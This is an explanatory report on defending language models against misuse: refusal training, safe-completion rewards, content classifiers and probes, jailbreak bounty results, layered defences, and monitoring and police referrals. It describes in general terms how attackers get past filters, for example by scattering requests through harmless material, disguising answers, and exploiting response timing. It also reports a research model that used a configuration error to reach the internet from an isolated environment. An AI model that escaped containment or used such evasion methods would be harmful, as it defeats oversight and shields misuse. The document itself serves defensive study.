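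However, a model's old behaviour can survive this training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, taught this kind of reasoning to six small models, using larger ones as teachers. When the researchers repeated requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, many drew a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer, internally, to the original model's answers than the safe ones were. So the researchers generated eight answers to each request and kept the one least like the original model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three sets of tests. It also lowered scores by 8 per cent on mathematics and 11 per cent on general knowledge, which are noticeable losses, although the researchers describe them as minimal.

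Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether a model's reasoning determines whether it refuses. They trained a linear probe on the activity of four open-weight reasoning models at the very start of their reasoning. The probe's predictions of whether the model would eventually refuse scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. About 74 per cent of the passages that looked like deliberation came after the outcome was settled.

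Deciding early can be reasonable, since many requests are plainly harmful or harmless. A more serious problem is that none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when the researchers switched reasoning on. Three complied more overall, and the fourth refused more. Existing methods for making these models reason more safely also mostly increased refusals.

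The finding doesn't contradict *SAVeR²*, because training can change every sentence of the reasoning without letting the later sentences reverse the decision. But it suggests that some reasoning models have the problem Qi and colleagues found, in that their reasoning now follows from an early commitment, as the rest of an answer once followed from its opening.

### Safe answers without a flat refusal

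Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, which makes the user's wording matter too much. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that o3 refused one request for technical details about igniting a firework composition but fully answered another for the same details in more neutral terms. They propose an alternative called safe-completion, which evaluates the answer instead, based on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer.

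During training, each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the product of the two. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most helpful answer that is still safe.

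OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which had this training, had a higher rate of safe answers than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. In a separate test on biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so a controlled comparison is more informative. OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained one. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. Automated grading found that it failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests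 about wrongdoing, though these failures were probably less severe.

The requests came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the results are better evidence of how the models handle ambiguous wording than of how they would withstand a patient attacker. Even so, an invented excuse helps much less against this method, because the excuse doesn't make the answer any less dangerous. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious variant that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and safer alternatives.

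### Can a model be fully robust?

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. A bigger model still has to balance helpfulness against safety, and each new ability creates new kinds of request for safety training to cover. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They allowed that a deeper change might help, such as bringing human values into training from the beginning instead of at the end.

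The later work on internal signals gives some grounds for optimism. If a model's internal activity marks an answer as harmful while the model is writing it, the information needed for a refusal is often already there, and training only has to link that information to refusing. The improvement Chua and colleagues achieved suggests this can work. But requests disguised as code produced a weaker signal than the others even during the answer, as one would expect if models keep gaining abilities faster than safety training can cover them.

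Some failures would remain even if that connection were perfect, because a virologist and a would-be attacker can send the same words. A model that refused everything would be fully robust, so the practical question is how much resistance a model can gain before it becomes useless to honest users. When the harm of a request depends on who is asking or what else they have asked, a system can't be both completely robust and fully useful without information from outside the conversation.

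That conflict doesn't arise for material that is harmful no matter who asks for it, such as CSAM. The difficulty there is that attackers can keep trying new forms of a request. This problem may be practical rather than fundamental, but results so far are discouraging, as GAO's tests of the leading platforms showed.

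## How do content filters around a model work?

A filter only has to decide whether a text may pass, so it avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety that many jailbreaks exploit. Developers can also replace it without changing the model. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, while developers can train a small classifier to recognize a new jailbreak within a week. However, every check uses computing power, and filters make mistakes of their own.

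### From word lists to language models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little computing power and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but individual words often don't show a message's purpose. If the list contains "wound", the filter will block a nurse's question that uses the word, and it will miss any threat that contains no listed words. Filters that learn from examples still have some of this weakness. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found that OpenAI's moderation tool sometimes flagged harmless exchanges containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

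That tool, the Moderation API, grew out of a classifier that Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They trained it on labelled examples of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harmful texts are rare in real traffic, so a random sample contains few for the classifier to learn from. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the texts that people label next. The later version tested in *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) also accepts images. It returns a confidence score for each category of harm, and developers choose the score at which their product blocks content.

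Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) used a specially trained language model to check both prompts and replies, an approach that Young (2025) credits it with pioneering in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Unlike a word list, a language model can take context into account. But instructions for making a chemical weapon can look like ordinary chemistry, so a filter for weapons advice needs a much more precise description of what to block than a filter for hate speech, which usually looks hateful.

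### Written rules and invented examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start with a constitution, which is a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In the paper's example on chemical weapons, forbidden help includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted help includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted items are essential because a classifier trained only on weapons questions could learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

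A language model without refusal training then writes requests covering every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It also adds many ordinary harmless requests. When a new threat appears, the company can add a rule and generate examples without waiting to collect real ones.

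The open-weight filter *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a similar method. Its developers divided their constitution into narrow subcategories and paired harmful examples with harmless ones from just across the boundary. They use the subcategories only to build and repair the filter. In use, the filter labels content safe or unsafe and gives the most relevant broad category. The developers can trace a mistake to a subcategory and generate more examples for it.

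Anthropic trained two classifiers on its examples. The input classifier checks the whole request and blocks forbidden subjects. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer would look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer.

The output classifier works while the answer is appearing, so that users don't have to wait for a complete one. After every token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To train it, Sharma and colleagues compare the score at each token with the label of the whole answer. If pₜ is the estimate after token t, the score is:

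score at t = (1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × max(p₁, …, pₜ)

ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first, each estimate counts separately. By the end, the score is the highest estimate so far, which matches actual use, where one high estimate ends the answer and no later estimate can restore it. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the classifier's weights.

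### Three thousand hours, then five days

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It gave red teamers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as successful if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that succeeded on all ten questions. One seemed to, but it relied on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

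The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while increasing computation by 23.7 per cent. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were carried out on the prototype, so nobody had yet shown that one system could both withstand such testing and keep refusals low.

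Willison criticised the test for counting only a single universal jailbreak as failure, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. In nine reports, attackers did get answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but no report had more than five answers as full as an unprotected model would give.

Sharma and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Their best attacker obtained fully detailed answers to 60 per cent of the questions. If a process had ten independent steps and each required such an answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But real steps aren't independent, and a person missing three answers may find them in a textbook or ask someone. The argument is therefore stronger for novices than for people with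 some training, and Willison is right that partial failures deserve attention.

The public challenge in February 2025 tested a more practical system against human attackers. Anthropic set eight questions on chemical weapons and gave anyone a week to try to make the system answer them. The system withstood the attempts for five days. By the end, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four had got answers to all eight questions. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's method to be borderline universal.

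Anthropic points out that the challenge helped attackers in two ways. Attackers learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, although a trained chemist could judge many answers without a grader.

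### Judging an answer together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, which left the input classifier with nothing obvious to catch. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request, which the output classifier never received.

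Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, though the disguise could be understood without seeing the request. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and the other lowered it to 49 per cent. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive worse advice. But the large difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

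Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the answer together with the request, a batch of tokens at a time. It needed no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. But it used a larger model to check answers than the old output classifier did, so filtering took about half again as much compute.

### A cheap first stage

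To use less compute, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which blocks or clears them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because users don't notice when the larger one clears an exchange. But it must miss very little harmful content, since the larger one never checks the exchanges it lets through.

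The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33c₂ + 0.10 × c₂, or 0.43c₂. More than three quarters of this was the cost of the first stage, so further savings had to come mainly from there.

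Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The model already calculates its internal activity to write the answer, so the probe only has to multiply those numbers by learned weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5 per cent of traffic escalated, the computation required falls to about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's.

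| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier and about a 29th (3.5 per cent) as much as the original pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 per cent to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

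The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But the table shows that a newer implementation of the original design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

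In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, red teamers found one high-risk jailbreak, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. No jailbreak got it to answer all eight to that standard. The final system's rate of high-risk jailbreaks is the lowest in the table, but the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts are independent and that rate is exact, the chance of finding one or none is still about 12 per cent. The final system is probably more robust than the original, but the table alone doesn't show by how much.

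A bounty programme can also miss flaws that specialists would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### What a probe can detect

Training a probe to classify an unfinished answer is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50 per cent, which is wrong for both. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the opening has little effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

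On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. For escalated exchanges, the final system therefore averages their scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent.

Anthropic believes probes are harder to fool than filters that read text, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activity than over its words. Tests at Google DeepMind only partly support this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes and prompted language models identify requests for help with cyberattacks. On existing jailbreaks, their chosen probe missed 2.4 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7 per cent.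 On attacks newly written for the study, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash 21 per cent. Neither was consistently better, which is a good reason to use both.

A probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this, but gives a longer text more chances to set off a false alarm. One such probe wrongly flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The chosen probe averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

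Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. In the study, the best results came from a cascade that allowed requests with low probe scores, blocked those with high scores, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade of this kind made fewer errors than Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost. The difference in errors was small relative to the uncertainty, so the evidence for the saving is stronger.

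A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, looked for a way to predict how good it will be. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmless example as more harmful than a random harmful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. For one family of models and one task, telling true statements from false ones, the lowest error they could reach was approximately

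E = 0.15 × N⁻⁰·²²

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14 per cent. The same type of law, with different constants, fitted five other tasks. Four of them were closer to what a filter does, including detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. This is encouraging, because one might fear that more capable models would be harder to monitor. But their tests measured how well probes classify a prepared set of prompts, and a real attacker can keep changing the prompt until the probe misses it.

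Other developers have adopted the technique. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that use the model's internal activity. For Astra, its next major model, it also improved how its safeguards handle evidence from several conversations, which helps when a user splits a task across them.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest:

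- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alarm in 54 is genuine. The filter is still useful, since it stops 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and bothers one honest user in 2,000. An alarm by itself is poor evidence against the person who set it off. It may justify stopping an answer, but closing an account or calling the police requires more evidence. If staff spent three minutes on each alarm, they would need more than 250 hours to find the 95 real cases.

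The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, the same filter would raise about 9,500 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so roughly two in three alarms would be correct. A filter can therefore look far less reliable on a service for the general public than in a test where half the prompts are attacks.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, but the filter then misses more attacks. Piet and colleagues measured one detector at two settings. It caught 98.0 per cent of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 95.8 per cent with a rate of 0.1 per cent. In the example of 10 million exchanges, the lower threshold would catch 98 harmful exchanges and raise 100,000 false alarms, while the higher one would catch about 96 and raise 10,000. Few people would accept 90,000 more false alarms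 to catch two more insults, but some would accept them to catch two more exchanges that help with a biological weapon, particularly if a second stage could clear most of the false alarms before users noticed.

Choosing a threshold therefore means judging how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues made this judgement explicit by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests are vastly more common than attacks, one missed attack would still count as much as 10,000 false alarms with the numbers in the example. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, so security professionals bear more of the errors.

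Filters in use differ widely in their false-positive rates. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured rates of 0.1 per cent for Llama Guard 4, 0.6 per cent for another Meta filter, PromptGuard, and 2.2 per cent for OpenAI's moderation tool. In the example, these rates would produce between 10,000 and 220,000 false alarms. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a filter is good, because it may simply block very little. In Young's tests, an older version of Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters passed 97 per cent of harmless prompts but caught only 22 per cent of harmful ones.

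### How filters age

Developers train a filter on the jailbreaks that exist at the time, and attackers then invent others. To measure the effect, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

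The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week without new human labels. The current detector labelled the week's prompts, and the researchers trained its replacement on those labels as if they were all correct. With false positives held at 0.1 per cent, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which matched the result of retraining with human labels. Labelling mistakes didn't accumulate, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new variants and learn from them. But when the researchers started with only one week of human labels instead of a month, the retrained detector could no longer reach such a low false-positive rate.

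The data probably make the problem look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a public website, each combined with different harmful requests. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it.

The retrained detector caught only 10 to 14 per cent of the successful attacks produced by two automated methods absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such unfamiliar attacks, which examines a prompt's effect instead of its wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor isolates the part of the prompt that seems to have overcome the safeguards and checks whether it also works with other harmful requests. It caught 51 per cent of the successful attacks from one method and 79 per cent from the other. The monitor is too slow and costly to run on every request,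 but analysts can use it to find new kinds of jailbreak and add them to the ordinary detector's training data.

### Good scores on familiar tests

A filter's published scores can overstate how well it handles new attacks. Young tested ten freely available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 written for the study, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0 per cent accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. An IBM filter that was mediocre on both sets had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent.

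Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would score about 38 per cent on the public set and 7 per cent on the new one, so a gap of 31 points can arise without any memorisation. This can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, since it classified roughly nine in ten of both the harmless and the harmful public prompts correctly. But the new prompts were also harder, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, one prompt that Young uses to illustrate the new attacks asks which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), a question many reasonable people would want a model to answer.

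Other studies point to the same problem with public tests. *GuardNet* (2026) found that a widely used detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data. Wu and Wei found that in many public collections, the words alone reveal which prompts are harmful, so even a simple probe soon scores almost perfectly. To prevent this, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that makes one of them harmful. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for help printing convincing banknotes, and the harmless one is about stage money.

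In Young's tests, two of the filters, both built from general-purpose language models, also answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, in 11 and 14 per cent of their responses. Accuracy scores don't capture this failure. Such an answer wouldn't reach the user if the product passed only the filter's verdict of safe or unsafe to the rest of the system.

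## Does adding more layers of defence help?

Every safeguard misses some attacks, so developers use several at once, an approach called defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Safety engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

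Having several layers also gives a developer some choice about which to rely on most. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model with stronger refusal training might need fewer restrictions on who can use it. The protection an extra layer adds depends mostly on whether it catches attacks that the others miss.

### When one attack fools both layers

Suppose two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. The share that gets past both is:

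P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the layers fail independently, the second still misses 10 per cent of what gets past the first, so the pair misses 1 per cent. If everything that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, the pair misses 10 per cent, and the second layer adds cost without catching anything more.

Real systems probably fall somewhere between. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks take a form that no layer recognises, and each layer independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each layer alone still misses about 10 per cent of attacks, but extra layers soon add little because the overall miss rate can't fall below 5 per cent.

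| Layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 5% of attacks fool every layer | Missed if failures coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

A developer gains more from adding a layer that uses different evidence than from adding another of the same kind. Anthropic's linear probe and text classifier worked better together because they tended to make different mistakes. Two filters trained on the same public jailbreaks probably miss the same attacks. Refusal training and a probe may also miss the same attacks, since a request disguised as code can look harmless in the model's internal activity.

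Layers that make different mistakes catch more attacks, but they also block more harmless requests, unless the system blocks only what both layers flag. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests and either can block alone, together they block nearly 2 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but only 1 per cent when their mistakes coincide.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which safeguard is weak, and combined tests can reveal faults that appear only when the safeguards run together. Multiplying the results of individual tests is a poor substitute for combined testing, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently of one another.

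### Published jailbreaks against complete systems

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters that a commercial product would have. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters together. They compiled 417 harmful prompts from five public test collections and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to seven models, mostly small open-weight ones but also GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They checked the prompts and answers with six filters, one at a time.

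Filters made a large difference. With no filter, one automated search method succeeded on 98 per cent of the prompts against Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 28 per cent of these attempts, and Llama Guard missed 8 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the researchers used as a filter, missed 1 per cent, and it missed at most 9 per cent for any combination of method and model. These miss rates include attempts that the target model refused, so for models that refuse often, fewer attacks would succeed than the rates suggest.

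Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every method they tried, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. *GuardrailAgent* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent for PromptGuard, so the version, the settings or the choice of prompts must matter a great deal. The results for o3 are better evidence. On prompts without a jailbreak, o3 caught 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 96 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent, in a tiny fraction of the time.

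Ordinary users would see fewer false alarms than the researchers, who chose harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. It is also debatable whether some of the prompts were harmless. One was about how to access a cash machine remotely, which a good filter might well block.

In the study, the input and output checks also tended to fail on the same attempts. Against the automated method on Mistral, OpenAI's tool missed 29 per cent of the prompts and 66 per cent of the answers. If those failures had been independent, about 19 per cent of attempts would have passed both checks (0.29 × 0.66 ≈ 0.19). The actual figure was 28 per cent, so nearly every attempt that passed the input check also passed the output check. With Llama Guard, 8 per cent passed both, twice as many as if the failures had been independent. The overlap isn't surprising when the same filter does both jobs, and the failures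 of two different filters might overlap less.

The people who designed these jailbreaks mostly weren't trying to evade filters. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues adapted the automated method to OpenAI's moderation tool. The original method had succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with no filter and 28.4 per cent with one. Adapting it raised the success rate to 88.3 per cent, but it then needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but one or two more rounds of automated work is little extra effort. The test covered only one method, one small model and one of the less sensitive filters, so a stronger filter might be harder to evade.

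Tests of models without filters therefore overstate the danger from someone who copies a published jailbreak, by a factor of more than three in this example. They overstate it much less when the attacker also tries to get past the filter.

### Hiding which layer blocked a request

Extra layers of defence add less protection if the system reveals which layer blocked a request. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 300 tries. Similarly, suppose an attacker needs about 100 attempts to get past each of two independent layers. If the system reveals only that a request failed, getting past both might take around 10,000 attempts. If it reveals which layer blocked the request, the total could be nearer 200, because the attempts add up instead of multiplying.

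In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that an attack designed for layered safeguards can defeat a system that stops ordinary jailbreaks. They also recommend several ways to make such attacks harder.

They advise developers to make all refusals look the same, whichever layer caused them. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the developer can have the main model write the refusal. This gives honest users less help, because someone whose harmless question set off a filter can't tell whether rewording it would work.

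Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a request, because a request that fails at the first check gets a faster reply. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running blocked requests through all the remaining stages anyway. This should add little computation if the filters rarely block harmless requests, and Anthropic's latest system refused only about one in 2,000 ordinary exchanges. It is harder to hide an output filter that stops an answer while the user is reading it. The developer would have to hold back every answer until it was complete, so all users would wait longer.

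An attacker can also practise on a copy of a safeguard, or a similar one, without touching the real system. McKenzie and colleagues consider this harder to prevent. They recommend that developers tightly control access to their safeguard models and avoid releasing them, or closely related models, as open weights or public moderation services. But small companies depend on public filters such as Llama Guard because they can't build their own. A large developer could publish one filter and protect its own products with another, provided the two differ enough. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training the private one on unpublished data or building it from an unreleased model.

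### Looking beyond a single exchange

Account monitoring can use evidence that isn't available to a filter checking a single exchange, so it should fail on different attacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists monitoring and access control as the two types of safeguard that developers apply at deployment. It also lists data filtering and further training of the model.

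Monitoring can lead to more cautious answers instead of a ban. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would become more careful with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). One user may therefore get a fuller answer than another to the same question. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning signs.

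OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external use of its models. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before each new stage, and outside parties test the most capable models' protections against misuse. OpenAI also says it delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

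Much of the November account is about containing models rather than stopping users, but it includes a good example of layered defence working. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access from what should have been an isolated environment. Monitors detected this, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The monitors worked even though the isolation had failed, because they tracked the model's behaviour and didn't depend on the same configuration.

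Account bans limit how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Bans only work this way if opening another account is difficult. Identity checks make it harder, but they do little against stolen access keys, like those the French-speaking activist used. A banned user can also go to another provider or download an open-weight model.

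Quick repairs limit how long a jailbreak remains useful. Having several layers helps even when their failures overlap, because a jailbreak must get past all of them, so repairing any one may be enough to stop it. If a company updates each of three layers every six weeks on a staggered schedule, an attacker faces a changed system every two weeks. But the company must first learn of the jailbreak, through its own monitoring or from an outside researcher, whom it may pay a bounty.

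### When should a company report a user to the police?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, or more than two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many led to an arrest, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. We can't tell from the figure alone whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

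OpenAI's policy, published in April, is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named all of a target, a method and a time. That flexibility is reasonable, since few people planning an attack would tell a chatbot all three, but it leaves more room for error. Trained staff review the automated flags in context, and OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

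In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI's referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

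The report may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom over things he typed in private. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that he was writing a story with the model, or that it had encouraged him. A company might prefer not to disclose such encouragement, which is a good reason to require it to hand over the relevant exchange in full.

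Monitoring also affects people whom nobody reports, because staff read some of the conversations that the software flags. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. Some may stop asking for help if they think a frightening sentence could lead to a police visit. Companies can reduce the intrusion by keeping records for a limited time, showing reviewers only the flagged passages at first, and logging who reads them.

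Human review is necessary but may not be enough. In the earlier illustration, a filter checking 10 million exchanges raised 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Suppose reviewers correctly confirm 90 per cent of the true alarms and mistakenly confirm 2 per cent of the false ones. They would report about 86 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. A second review with the same accuracy would cut this to about 77 and 2, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two people reading the same ambiguous transcript may well misread it in the same way. Giving the second reviewer more evidence means reading more of the user's private conversations.

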